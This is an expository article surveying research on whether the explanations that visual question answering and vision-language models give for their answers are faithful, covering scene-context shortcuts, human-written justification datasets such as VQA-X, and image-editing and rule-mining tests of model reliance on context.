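# Plausible but Unfaithful Explanations in Visual Question Answering: How Scene Context Stands In for Evidence

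## Plausible explanations, faithful explanations and scene-context shortcuts

In visual question answering (VQA), a system receives an image and a written question about it in ordinary language, such as "What is the man holding?", and returns an answer, often only a word or two. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed the open-ended form of the task and named helping visually impaired people as one of its uses. They released about 760,000 questions on about 250,000 images. Because the answers are short, a program can score them.

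An answer alone gives a user little basis for judging it, so researchers have also built systems that write a rationale, a sentence or passage that gives reasons for the answer. Vision-language models (VLMs), language models that also take images as input, will write one on request, and many write a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. A rationale may not describe how the model reached its answer, though readers will naturally assume it does. If a model answers "surfboard, because he is holding a board", the sea in the background may have produced the word "surfboard", and the reason may just be what people usually write about such pictures.

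### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

The usual terms for this problem come from research on text. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led the model to its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a system with an extra component that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. These explanations sound reasonable, but the imitation does not tie them to what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case. For example, a judge shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might believe that the accompanying explanation shows the model's reasoning.

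On this view, people's opinions of an explanation measure only its plausibility. A reader who could tell whether the explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct outputs, but none of the highlights would reflect how the model made its decisions.

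They also doubted that any explanation could be perfectly faithful, since simplifying the decision process leaves out part of it, and they asked for measures of how faithful an explanation is. Researchers have not agreed on one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and the indirect tests rely on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

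### Why objects and settings go together

Most questions about an image can be answered from one part of it, which is the evidence. The rest of the image, such as the background and the other objects usually found there, is the scene context. If the question is what a man is holding, the object in his hands is the evidence and the sea behind him is scene context.

Photograph collections often show objects in their usual surroundings. Much VQA research uses pictures from COCO, which Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, assembled from 328,000 images. They wanted everyday scenes instead of single objects in the middle of the frame, partly because many objects are too small or too ambiguous to identify without their surroundings. So they searched Flickr, where amateurs upload their photographs, for pairs of objects ("dog + car") and for objects together with scenes. But people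 tend to photograph surfboards where they surf, and *Visual Analytics for Efficient Image Exploration and User-Guided Image Captioning* (2023) reports that environmental features such as waves dominate COCO's surfboard images. Skis almost always appear with a person. In COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with added labels for backgrounds such as sky and grass, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, counted 2,209 images that show skis with a person and 29 that show skis without one.

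The setting is a weaker clue than these figures suggest when the task is only to say whether an object is present. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) identifies each object's strong context cues, which are things that usually appear with the object and fill more of the picture than it does. Of 750 test images with a surfboard, 147 lacked those cues or showed too little of them to count. Another 4,011 images had a cue but no surfboard. A system that reported a surfboard whenever a cue was present would therefore be wrong far more often than right.

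The wording of a question can make its answer easier to guess from the scene. "What is the man holding?" implies that he is holding something, and at the seaside a surfboard is a likely answer. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched for combinations of question words and pictured objects that predict an answer in VQA v2, a widely used dataset with about 1.1 million questions on COCO images. When the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket, "tennis" is correct for 98% of the 667 matching training examples and 99% of the 291 in the validation set, which is not used for training.

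Such a regularity is a shortcut because it lets a model answer typical cases correctly without using the evidence. Some shortcuts don't require the picture. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) describes VQA models that relied on the most common training answer for a question type, such as "white" for questions that begin "What color is the". Scene-context shortcuts do use the picture, but they rely on the wrong part of it.

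In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a small example to show why ordinary tests miss shortcuts. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance when the shapes moved elsewhere, because it had learned location. It could also have classified the original pictures by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the stars were bigger. Tests with the same arrangement cannot distinguish these rules. Training cannot either, because the network learns whatever feature is enough to separate the answers in the training data.

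### Two models at the seaside

Suppose a test has 1,000 seaside pictures, each with the question "What is the man holding?" He holds a surfboard in 900 of them and a paddle in the other 100. Model A bases its answer on the object and is right on 95% of each group. Model B answers "surfboard" whenever the sea is in view. Both models give the same rationale for every "surfboard" answer, "he is holding a board".

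| | 900 surfboard pictures | 100 paddle pictures | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (reads the object) | 855 right (95%) | 95 right (95%) | 950 right (95%) |
| Model B (goes by the sea) | 900 right (100%) | 0 right (0%) | 900 right (90%) |

Overall accuracy does not show that B works on a different principle from A, because B scores only five points lower. Even that gap depends on the mix of pictures, since B's score is the share of surfboards in the test. With 960 surfboards and 40 paddles, B would score 96% and beat A. On the 900 typical pictures alone, B is already ahead, with a perfect score.

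Readers' ratings do no better. On the 855 surfboard pictures that A gets right, both models give the same answer and the same sentence about the same image. Readers have nothing else to judge by, so any difference between the two models' ratings is noise. On the remaining 45, A gives a wrong answer and readers will probably rate its explanation poorly, while B's answer and rationale are both true. B's explanations therefore get better ratings on the typical pictures overall. Its rationale is true on these pictures because "he is holding a board" can hardly be false when "surfboard" is the right answer.

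In the same example, training on answers alone rewards a model for learning which answer is most common. A common training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A model that gives "surfboard" and "paddle" equal probability has an average penalty of about 0.69 per picture. If it learns only that nine in ten of these men hold surfboards, the average falls to about 0.33, even though the model ignores what is in their hands. The 100 paddle pictures account for 0.23 of that 0.33. Training therefore still puts some pressure on the model to learn the object, but most of that pressure comes from the exceptions, which are scarce in a collection of ordinary photographs.

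Real systems seldom rely on scene context as completely as B does, but the tendency is easy to find. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) report performance gaps of 5 to 11 percentage points between objects shown alongside typical objects and those shown alongside atypical ones, across five families of current vision models.

### Four things a rationale can do

Research on images uses the word "faithful" in two senses, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) name in *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*. Behavioral faithfulness means that the reasoning reflects the decision process, which is what Jacovi and Goldberg meant by the word. Perceptual faithfulness means that the reasoning describes what is in the picture. This is better called truth about the image, and a rationale can be true about the image and still misrepresent how the model reached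 its answer.

B's rationale is false for every paddle picture, as anyone who looks at the picture can see. But a false rationale is not necessarily unfaithful. When A mistakes a paddle for a surfboard, its rationale "he is holding a board" is untrue but accurately describes what went wrong. Li and colleagues give an example from a real model that was asked about the color of a bicycle. It wrote that the bicycle was yellow and answered "yellow". The answer agreed with the reasoning, but the color was wrong, which they attribute to a yellow bus nearby.

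A rationale can also be true of the image but play no part in producing the answer. B's rationales for the 900 surfboard pictures are an example. The man is holding a board, which would be an excellent reason to answer "surfboard", but B did not use it. A reader who checks the rationale against the picture will find it accurate and cannot tell from the picture that B ignored the board.

Explanations that omit part of the reason are harder to judge. Suppose a hypothetical Model C detects something long and flat in the man's hands and answers "surfboard" because of the waves. The explanation "he is holding a board" is true and gives part of the real reason, but it omits the waves, without which the model would have answered differently. A yes-or-no judgment of faithfulness doesn't suit this case well, because the omission matters more the more the waves contributed to the answer, and that contribution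 has to be measured.

Finally, a rationale can cite the context openly, as in "there are waves behind him, so it is probably a surfboard". Many readers would find this a weak reason when the board is in plain view, but for B it would be the faithful one. Selecting rationales by how much people like them therefore risks discarding the faithful rationale and keeping the misleading one. Openly mentioning a cue, or cue acknowledgment, still doesn't prove that the model relied on it, because A could write the same sentence after recognizing the board itself.

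### When the setting is the evidence

The background can still be legitimate evidence. Agrawal and colleagues intended some VQA questions to be about background details and underlying context. If the question is "Where was this taken?", the sea in the picture is the evidence. Dancette and colleagues found a case in which the misleading cue is an object, a racket, rather than the background. The question is what sport field is in the background, and the correct answer is soccer.

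Context can also be the best evidence available. If the man's body hides most of the board, a person would use the waves to work out what it is, and it would be odd to forbid a model from doing the same. Singh and colleagues made this point about methods that try to remove all context from a model, arguing that context "cannot be simply removed" because it remains useful for recognition. They aimed for a model that recognizes skis without a skier and does no worse when a skier is present.

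What counts as a shortcut thus depends on the task, and researchers have not been very explicit about how they decide. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined 287 papers on spurious correlations. Only 12 used a causal definition. Far more considered whether the correlation holds up on new data (126 papers), is relevant to the task (104), is harmful (80) or is one that a human would use (53). They conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data itself and mostly reflects what developers or users expect.

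That conclusion is correct but incomplete, because in VQA the question does much to set the expectation. "What is the man holding?" is about his hands. If the object is visible, a model that would give the same answer whatever he held has not answered the question, even if it is right 90% of the time. If the object is hidden, the model can reasonably guess from the sea, and a good rationale would present the answer as a guess. Most of the errors that Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* are easy to classify this way, such as a person judged to be wet because there is a lake nearby.

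### What causes what

Whether a rationale is faithful depends on how the model produced it. The rationale may lead to the answer, as when the model derives "he is holding a board" from the picture and then infers "surfboard" from that. Alternatively, hidden features, the model's internal numerical representation of the image and question, can produce the answer directly and also produce a suitable rationale that has no influence on the answer. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, draw both structures for vision-language models and point out that high accuracy is compatible with either.

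A post hoc rationale, which the model produces after the answer is fixed, cannot have caused the answer, but a rationale that comes first might have. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in text-only models. They distinguish a "causal chain", in which the reasoning produces the answer, from a "common cause", in which the instruction produces both. They first corrupted the written reasoning, left the instruction alone, and checked whether the answer changed. Then they kept the reasoning fixed and added to the instruction a remark that some wrong answer was probably correct. If the reasoning produces the answer, corrupting the reasoning should change the answer and adding the remark should not.

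GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, behaved in both ways. On school math word problems, corrupted reasoning cut its accuracy from 74% to 2%, and the misleading remark made no difference. On sums with six- and nine-digit numbers, corrupted reasoning cut accuracy only from 78% to 76%, while the remark cut it to 23%. The model's answers to these sums hardly depended on the digit-by-digit addition it had written out before them.

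Most behavior falls between these poles. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) extended the experiments to newer models. They think a language model's real behavior is probably a mixture of reasoning and after-the-fact explaining. They also found that models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers came closer to the causal chain, while models trained to imitate the outputs of larger ones did not. This is encouraging for mathematics and logic, the subjects they tested, but it is weaker evidence about pictures, where there is an extra way to go wrong.

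A model's answer can depend on its rationale even when the rationale doesn't depend on the object it cites. A version of Model B might write "he is holding a board" because the sea is in view, and then answer "surfboard" because of that sentence. Corrupting the sentence would change the answer, so the model would pass the test for a causal chain, even though the object in the man's hands played no part. Li and colleagues' yellow bicycle looks like such a case, with the bus in place of the sea. To catch this, a test has to check whether the cited object in the image made any difference to the output. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) attempts this by editing the cited things in the picture and asking the question again.

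## 2016 to 2018: explanations learned from human justifications

The first neural networks that wrote reasons for visual decisions learned from sentences written by people. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, described what they believed was the first such system. It identified birds instead of answering questions. A classifier assigned a photograph to one of 200 North American species, and a second network, the generator, completed a sentence such as "This is a western grebe because ...".

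Hendricks and colleagues distinguished introspection, which explains how a model arrived at its output ("filter 2 has a high activation"), from justification, which explains why the visible evidence is compatible with that output ("it has red eyes"). They chose justification because they thought it would be more useful to people who know little about computer vision.

### Sentences that identify the species

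They wanted each sentence to be true of the photograph and specific to the species. "A large bird with a white neck" may be true of a western grebe, but it also fits a Laysan albatross. The generator therefore received both the image and the species the classifier had predicted. It produced a sentence one word at a time, computing a probability for every possible next word at each step.

Training minimized L − λR, where L is a penalty, R is an expected reward and λ sets the balance between them. The penalty was high when the generator gave a low probability to the next word of a human description of the same photograph. For the reward, the generator produced a whole sentence, and a separate network tried to identify the species from that sentence alone. The reward was the probability that this network gave to the correct species.

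The network that computed the reward did not receive the photograph as input, so "it has a red eye" earned the same reward whether or not the eye was visible. Only the penalty linked the sentence to the photograph, and a generator can also reduce that penalty by learning what people usually write about a species. The human sentences came from CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs with five descriptions each. The people who wrote the descriptions were not trying to explain a classification.

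Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five models for 91 photographs, and the full model had the best average rank, 2.78. A model that was given only the species, and so wrote the same sentence for every bird of that species, came second at 2.92. A model that was given the photograph but not the species did worse, at 3.11. These gaps are small and there were only two judges, but a sentence typical of the species evidently did well even with experts.

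Knowing the species can help the generator when the picture is unclear, but it can also make it describe attributes the bird lacks. When Hendricks and colleagues paired a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a brightly colored species, the generated sentence included colors that the swallow did not have. The picture still had some influence, since the generator got the colors roughly right for a Baltimore oriole with the same wrong label.

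Correct labels can cause the same error. In *FLEX*, Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2019) show two photographs of Le Conte's sparrows for which the 2016 model wrote the same sentence about black streaks on the crown, although one photograph shows no streaks. Much like the sea in the surfboard example, the species label makes an attribute likely, and the generator can mention the attribute without finding it in the picture.

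### Checking each phrase against the picture

Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, acknowledged this problem and added a check:

1. The 2016 generator produces 100 candidate sentences for a photograph.
2. A program that labels parts of speech extracts the attribute phrases from each sentence, such as "red beak" and "black face".
3. A network that learned from a large general collection of labeled images looks for each phrase in the photograph. It returns the best-matching box and a score for the match.
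4. Another network, the phrase critic, takes all the phrases, boxes and match scores for a sentence and computes a single score.
5. The system discards sentences that the generator itself considers very improbable, which are often ungrammatical, and keeps the remaining sentence with the highest critic score.

The critic is necessary because match scores for different phrases are not comparable. A correctly located "yellow belly" may score far lower than a correctly located "yellow eye", since a belly has no clear edge. To train the critic, Hendricks and colleagues made ten false sentences for each photograph by changing attributes, such as "red head" to "black head". If the true sentence scores p and the false one n, the training penalty is max(0, n − p + 1), which is zero only when the true sentence scores at least one point higher.

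Crowd workers then checked the chosen sentences for 2,000 test photographs. The share with every phrase correct rose from 52.10% without the critic to 61.97% with it. Averaging the match scores instead gave 49.85%, which was worse than using no critic. Nearly four in ten sentences still contained an error with the critic, including one that gave a bird a red beak when its beak was black and it was holding a red fruit.

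The critic checks whether a sentence is true of the image, and none of its inputs describe how the classifier chose the species. Hendricks and colleagues also used it to detect captions with one wrong word, a task with no decision to explain, and it was right 87% of the time. In the seaside example, it should approve Model B's sentence whenever the image contains a board.

An explanation may also name a true attribute that affects the classifier's prediction less than one it omits. Wickramanayake and colleagues tested a classifier on a photograph of a cardinal, a bird that people recognize by its black cheek patch. The classifier was 96% confident that the bird was a cardinal, but its confidence fell to 77% when they covered the cheek patch and to 67% when they covered the crown. "Because it has a black cheek patch" would be true of this bird but would omit the crown, which mattered more.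 This is only one photograph, and the covered areas may differ in size, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

Hendricks and colleagues also generated reasons why a bird was not another species. For example, a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant because it "does not have a long flat bill". To find this reason, the system took the explanation for a similar-looking photograph of a cormorant and selected the attribute that fitted the auklet worst. Hendricks and colleagues did not edit the auklet's bill to see whether the classifier would change its answer, so this too is a comparison between species, not a test of the classifier.

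### Collecting human reasons

The bird system had learned from descriptions because nobody had collected suitable explanations. For *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) therefore asked people for explanations and released them as two datasets, VQA-X for visual questions and ACT-X for human activities.

| | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 28,180 | 18,030 |
| What people explained | 32,886 question-answer pairs | 397 activities |
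| Written explanations | 41,817 | 54,090 |
| Average length | 8.6 words | 14.0 words |
| Human markings of the evidence | 6,000 | 6,000 |

*Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work on VQA-X and ACT-X, describes how the explanations were collected. For VQA-X, the researchers favored questions that, according to earlier annotations, a person must be at least nine years old to answer, because it is hard to explain something as simple as why a banana looks yellow. Annotators saw the image, question and answer, and wrote a clause that could follow "because". For ACT-X, they completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because" in at least ten words, without naming the activity.

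For each image, three other crowd workers outlined the objects or regions that best justified the given answer. Park and colleagues used these outlines only for evaluation.

VQA-X also includes 6,800 complementary pairs, each consisting of two similar images with the same question but different answers. Park and colleagues wanted these pairs to reveal whether an explanation names the right evidence or only repeats what usually goes with that type of question. In one pair, the question is whether the water is calm. Their model's explanations mention waves and foam for the rough water and the reflection of the sun for the calm water.

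Such pairs are useful for studying scene context because the setting stays roughly the same while the answer changes. They are a weaker test of a generator that receives the answer as an input. Given "no" or "yes" to the question about calm water, the generator could write about waves or their absence without using visual evidence of the water's state.

### From answer to pointing map to sentence

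Park and colleagues trained the Pointing and Justification model (PJ-X) on this data. It has an answering part and an explaining part, and the explaining part does receive the answer.

The answering part divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid and computes numerical features for each cell. It combines these features with the question to produce an attention map, which assigns each cell a weight so that the weights add up to 1. The model uses these weights to average the cells' features, combines the average with the question again, and chooses one of the 3,000 most common answers.

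The explaining part then combines the chosen answer with the image and the question to produce a new attention map, which the paper calls visual pointing. A cell with score sᵢ has weight exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all 196 cells. These weights give a new average of the image features. A generator uses this average, the question and the answer to write the sentence word by word.

The sentence is thus a post hoc rationale by design. The model also produces the pointing map after the answer, and this map may highlight different things from the map used to answer. In the 2016 version, the model attended to the skis and legs when it answered "skiing", while the explanation map covered other evidence. Park and colleagues wrote in that version that the model need not attend to the same evidence when it answers and when it justifies. Across VQA-X, the rank correlation between the two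 maps was 0.46, where 1 means they rank the cells identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

In the 2018 version, Park and colleagues compared both maps with regions that people had outlined. On VQA-X, the correlation was 0.34 for the pointing map and 0.22 for the answering map. On ACT-X, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.01, respectively. They concluded that learning to write explanations helps a model locate the evidence, which is reasonable if the aim is to find what a person would point to. But the ACT-X result is worrying if the pointing map is meant to show how the model recognized the activity. The model chose its answer with a map almost unrelated to the human one, then displayed a different map that was closer to it. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what influenced an answer, so this suggests, but does not prove, that the displayed map misrepresents how the model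 chose its answer.

Explanations of wrong answers are also harder to interpret than they look. Asked "Should we stop?" about a picture with a red light, the 2016 version answered "no" and explained, "Because the light is green." Park and colleagues suggested that the model had mistaken the color of the light. It may have, but the part that generates explanations had received "no" as an input, and people usually explain not stopping by saying the light is green. The model could have given the same explanation even if it had answered "no" because of moving traffic.

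### Why the training target produces plausibility

The VQA-X annotators explained the correct answer and never saw what any model had computed. Training on their sentences teaches a generator to predict what a person would write, given the picture, the question and the answer. Suppose 95 of 100 annotators write "he is holding a board" for the surfboard pictures and five mention the waves. A generator that minimizes its training loss will give these reasons probabilities of 95% and 5%, so it will nearly always write about the board. The probabilities are the same whether it is explaining Model A, which uses the object, or Model B, which uses the sea, so the faithful reason for Model B gets a probability of only 5%.

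PJ-X's explanation generator receives some features from the part of the model that answers the question, so traces of how the model reached its answer could affect the explanation. But training rewards the generator for using those traces only when they help predict the annotators' words.

Better training sentences are hard to obtain. For *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues asked people to watch driving videos and explain the driver's actions as a driving instructor would. They acknowledged that these explanations were often an observer's rationalizations, and that nobody can collect human explanations of what a neural network controlling a car was "thinking". Later researchers have tried to draw the content of explanations from the network itself. The method in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*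 (2024) selects the classifier's most influential neurons, labels each with a phrase describing the pattern it detects, and turns these phrases into a sentence.

The usual automatic scores have the same limitation as the training data, because they compare a generated sentence with the annotators' sentences. BLEU counts shared word sequences. METEOR also matches synonyms, and CIDEr gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the dataset. None of them uses information about the model's processing, and a model can score as well without the picture as with it. In the bird study, the model given only the species had a CIDEr score of 43.8, against 42.0 for the model given only the photograph.

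Kayser and colleagues (2021) noted in *e-ViL* that many VQA-X explanations can be guessed from the answer. If the answer is "surfing", for example, a likely explanation is that the woman is riding a wave on a surfboard. Park and colleagues had already found that 29.7% of the explanations their 2016 model generated for VQA-X's validation questions were exact copies of training sentences, compared with 0.66% for ACT-X. VQA-X was smaller then, and most of its questions had only one explanation.

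Ambsdorf (2023), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, directly tested the effect of the image using e-UG, a model from *e-ViL* in which one network answers the question and another writes the explanation. The full model had a METEOR score of 20.56 on VQA-X. The score was 21.63 when the explanation network received only the question and answer, without image features, and 17.97 when it received only the answer. Ambsdorf cautions that differences of a point or so may come from random variation in training. Removing the image features therefore did not necessarily improve the explanations, but it did not lower the METEOR score either.

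These scores are not very good measures of plausibility either. Kayser and colleagues compared them with people's ratings of 3,566 generated explanations. On VQA-X, METEOR correlated with the ratings at 0.44. On a harder dataset about scenes from films, the correlation was 0.11 for METEOR and 0.04 for the usual version of BLEU.

Park and colleagues also asked people to compare PJ-X's explanations with human ones, without telling them which was which. In 45.1% of VQA-X cases, most judges considered the generated explanation at least as good as the human one. This is direct evidence of plausibility. Later studies examined how much such judgments depend on seeing the image.

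### What justifications are good for

Park and colleagues acknowledged that PJ-X justified its answers post hoc, and in the 2016 version they warned that the text may not directly reflect the decision process. Such a justification can still be useful. If a bird identification app correctly identifies a grebe and mentions its red eye, the user learns how to recognize the next one, whatever the classifier relied on. The user can also look for the red eye and reject the answer if it isn't there. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown reported an experiment in which justifications in ordinary language significantly helped people decide whether a model's predictions were accurate.

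Park and colleagues found a similar benefit. They showed people an image, a question and the correct answer, but not the model's answer, and asked whether the model had answered correctly. The model was right in half of the cases. On VQA-X, people judged correctly 57.5% of the time without an explanation and 70.0% with PJ-X's sentence and pointing map. On ACT-X, their accuracy rose from 51.5% to 80.5%.

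The improvement is large, but as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, better decisions do not show that an explanation is faithful. PJ-X generates its explanation to fit its predicted answer, so the explanation often reveals that answer. If the correct answer is "paddle" and the explanation is "he is holding a board", the model was evidently wrong. A careful judge could catch all of Model B's errors this way without learning that it relies on the sea to choose its answers. The experiment shows that people can use these explanations to detect errors when they already know the correct answer, which users of a VQA system usually don't.

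Kim and colleagues made a similar distinction for self-driving cars. They thought rationalizations could help people accept the technology but would be less helpful for understanding what causes the car's behavior. A passenger who hears "the car is moving because the light turned green" will expect it to wait at the next red light. If the car was really following the one in front, that expectation could be dangerously wrong. Wu and Mooney (2018) objected to PJ-X on much the same grounds in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*. They argued that explanations should follow the system's actual processing so that users trust it "for the right reasons".

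## From 2018: finding scene-context shortcuts in the answers

To tell whether an explanation matches what a model did, researchers need to know which parts of the picture affected the answer. From 2018 onward, several groups studied this without looking at explanations. Most changed something that should not affect the answer and counted how often the answer changed.

An early demonstration came from *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), which studied how image captioning models choose between "man" and "woman" when describing a picture. In the study's COCO images, men outnumbered women by about three to one. A standard captioning model used the wrong gender word for 34% of the women and 4% of the men. It also exaggerated patterns in the data. When human captions mentioned a person and a motorcycle, they used a male word 40% of the time, but the model did so 81%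 of the time.

Their own model, Equalizer, adds two penalties to the usual captioning penalty. The Appearance Confusion Loss applies to copies of the images with the person covered by a patch of average color. It is the difference between the probabilities of "man" and "woman", so it is lowest when the model gives the two equal probability with only the setting visible. The Confident Loss applies to the original images. For a picture of a woman, it is roughly the probability of "man" divided by the probability of "woman". If the model gives "woman" 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3, the loss is only 0.4, so the model can still use a neutral word when the picture is unclear.

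Equalizer cut the error rate from 12.8% to 7.0%, and from 19.3% to 8.1% on a test set with equal numbers of men and women. Some of this gain came from using gender-neutral words more often, and the share of men it correctly described as men fell from 75% to 59%.

A model can also base a correct word on the wrong evidence. Burns and colleagues covered one part of each image at a time to find which part mattered most to the word "man". For the standard model, that part was on the person in only 40% of the images. For Equalizer, the figure was 51%, so the most important part was still outside the person in about half of the images.

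### Erasing objects from the picture

Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, tested VQA models by editing pictures automatically. Their program erases an object, and a neural network fills the gap with plausible background. The model then answers the same question about both versions. In one example, the question is about the color of a surfboard, and the program erases the person.

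The program treats an object as irrelevant if neither the question nor the answer mentions it. A list of synonyms helps it recognize, for example, that "biker" refers to a person. The program erases only objects that cover less than 10% of the image and barely overlap with anything the question mentions. Agarwal and colleagues restricted the test to questions on which all ten human annotators gave the same answer.

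The tests covered a simple model, an attention model that weights different parts of the image, and a modular model that breaks each question into subtasks. If the models relied only on the evidence, none of their answers should have changed.

| | Simple model | Attention model | Modular model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original images | 60.21% | 70.26% | 66.04% |
| Answers that changed | 17.89% | 7.85% | 6.52% |
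| From right to wrong | 7.44% | 3.47% | 2.85% |
| From wrong to right | 6.93% | 2.79% | 2.55% |
| From one wrong answer to another | 3.53% | 1.58% | 1.12% |

The most accurate model was not the most stable. Agarwal and colleagues found the changes from wrong to right answers especially revealing. The models chose among 3,000 answers, so if the edit had just pushed the simple model to a random answer, about 0.013% of cases would have changed from wrong to right, instead of 6.93%. This comparison overstates the point, because a model whose answer changes after an edit does not choose evenly among the 3,000 answers. On a yes-or-no question, for example, almost any change from a wrong answer produces the right one.

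Flaws in the editing could also change an answer. Three people checked 4,960 edited images, all from cases where at least one model had changed its answer. In 91% of these cases, all three agreed that the original answer was still correct. So the edits had rarely destroyed the evidence, although people may overlook smudges that affect a neural network. Larger gaps are harder to fill convincingly, yet the size of the erased object made little difference, which is some evidence against smudges as the main cause. A good control would be to repaint patches of plain background and count how many answers change.

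The definition of an irrelevant object is also rough. In one example, all three models switched to "tennis" after the program erased a ball from a soccer field. The question had not mentioned the ball, but a person would reasonably use it to identify the sport. Although the models should still have recognized the field and the players, they had lost some legitimate evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues also erased relevant objects. For counting questions, the program erased one of the counted objects, so a model that had answered "three" should now answer "two". The models failed to lower their answer by exactly one for 78% to 81% of the edited images. Much of this was poor counting, since they had counted correctly in only 39% to 50% of the original images. But in about 30% of cases, a model was right before the edit and wrong after it. In one picture, the models failed to answer zero after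 the program erased the only dog.

Additional training on edited pictures cut the attention model's failure rate on counting from 78% to 53%, with almost no loss of accuracy. For irrelevant objects, the number of changed answers fell by only about 5% or 6%. Agarwal and colleagues also examined the attention model's attention maps to see why its answers changed, but the maps were too diffuse to single out any object.

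### Mining rules and finding their exceptions

Dancette and colleagues left the pictures alone and looked for ordinary images on which a shortcut fails. Their rule that links rackets with "tennis" illustrates the procedure:

1. A program reduces each training example to a checklist. It records which of about 13,000 words the question contains, which of 1,600 kinds of object a detector found in the image, and what the correct answer is.
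2. A search algorithm finds combinations that occur in at least about eight examples. One combination is "what", "sport", a racket and the answer "tennis".
3. The program turns this into a rule that answers "tennis" whenever the other three are present. It discards rules that are right for less than 30% of the matching training examples, and when the same conditions suggest several answers, it keeps the most reliable one. The tennis rule, at 98%, passes easily.
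4. The program then looks for exceptions in the validation set and finds three. One of them is the question about the sport field in the background, to which the correct answer is "soccer".

The VQA models UpDown and ViLBERT both answered "tennis" to this question. A model given the question without the image answered "baseball", so the wording alone probably does not explain their error.

Dancette and colleagues found about 1.12 million rules, roughly 90% of which combine words with objects. They then built VQA-CounterExamples (VQA-CE), a set of 63,298 validation examples for which every applicable rule gives the wrong answer. For another 147,681 "easy" examples, at least one rule gives the right answer.

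| | All examples | Easy examples | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined rules alone | 42.3% | 61.1% | 0% |
| Question only | 44.1% | 58.6% | 11.6% |
| UpDown | 63.5% | 76.7% | 33.9% |
| BLOCK | 63.9% | 77.7% | 32.9% |
| ViLBERT | 67.8% | 80.5% | 39.2% |

BLOCK, another VQA model, scores slightly higher overall than UpDown but does worse on the counterexamples. Someone who chose between the two by overall accuracy would pick the model that is less reliable when the rules fail.

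Shortcuts explain only part of the large gap between easy examples and counterexamples. The counterexamples include fewer yes-or-no questions and more unusual answers, so a model with no shortcuts would probably find them harder too. Checking whether a model makes the same mistakes as a particular rule is more informative. One rule answers "surfing" when the question contains "doing" and the detector finds a man, a surfboard and a hand. It is right for about 48 of the 55 validation examples that meet these conditions. UpDown and ViLBERT answered "surfing" for all 55, including the roughly seven where that was wrong. The question-only model did so for only 24% of them.

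Dancette and colleagues picked this rule from a very large number because the models' answers matched it so closely. Some of the other rules they list apply to only three or five validation examples, and with so many rules, a few would match perfectly by chance. The surfing rule applies to more examples, and it describes behavior much like Model B's.

Not every mined rule relies on scene context, however. Another rule gives "pizza" when the question contains "what" and "eating" and the picture contains a pizza and an arm. This rule is crude because it doesn't depend on whether anyone is eating the pizza, but the pizza is usually the right evidence for the answer. VQA-CE therefore tests for reliance on simple combinations of words and objects, only some of which involve the setting.

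Dancette and colleagues also tested seven methods for reducing bias, most of which target reliance on the question's wording. These methods had raised UpDown's accuracy by 5 to 20 points on the test they were designed for, but on the counterexamples their effects ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.5. Making a model depend less on the question evidently did little to stop it from using the wrong part of the picture.

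### Choosing a rationale by matching words

Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) is a dataset of multiple-choice questions about pictures. A model first chooses one of four answers, then receives the correct answer and chooses one of four rationales for it. The text refers to people with tags such as "[person1]", which link them to regions of the image.

Ye and Kovashka (2021), in *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, found that a model could often choose the correct option by matching the tags that name people in the question and the options. The correct answer shared the most tags with the question 67.8% of the time, and the correct rationale did so 65.2% of the time. The people who wrote the correct options naturally repeated the tags of whoever the question was about.

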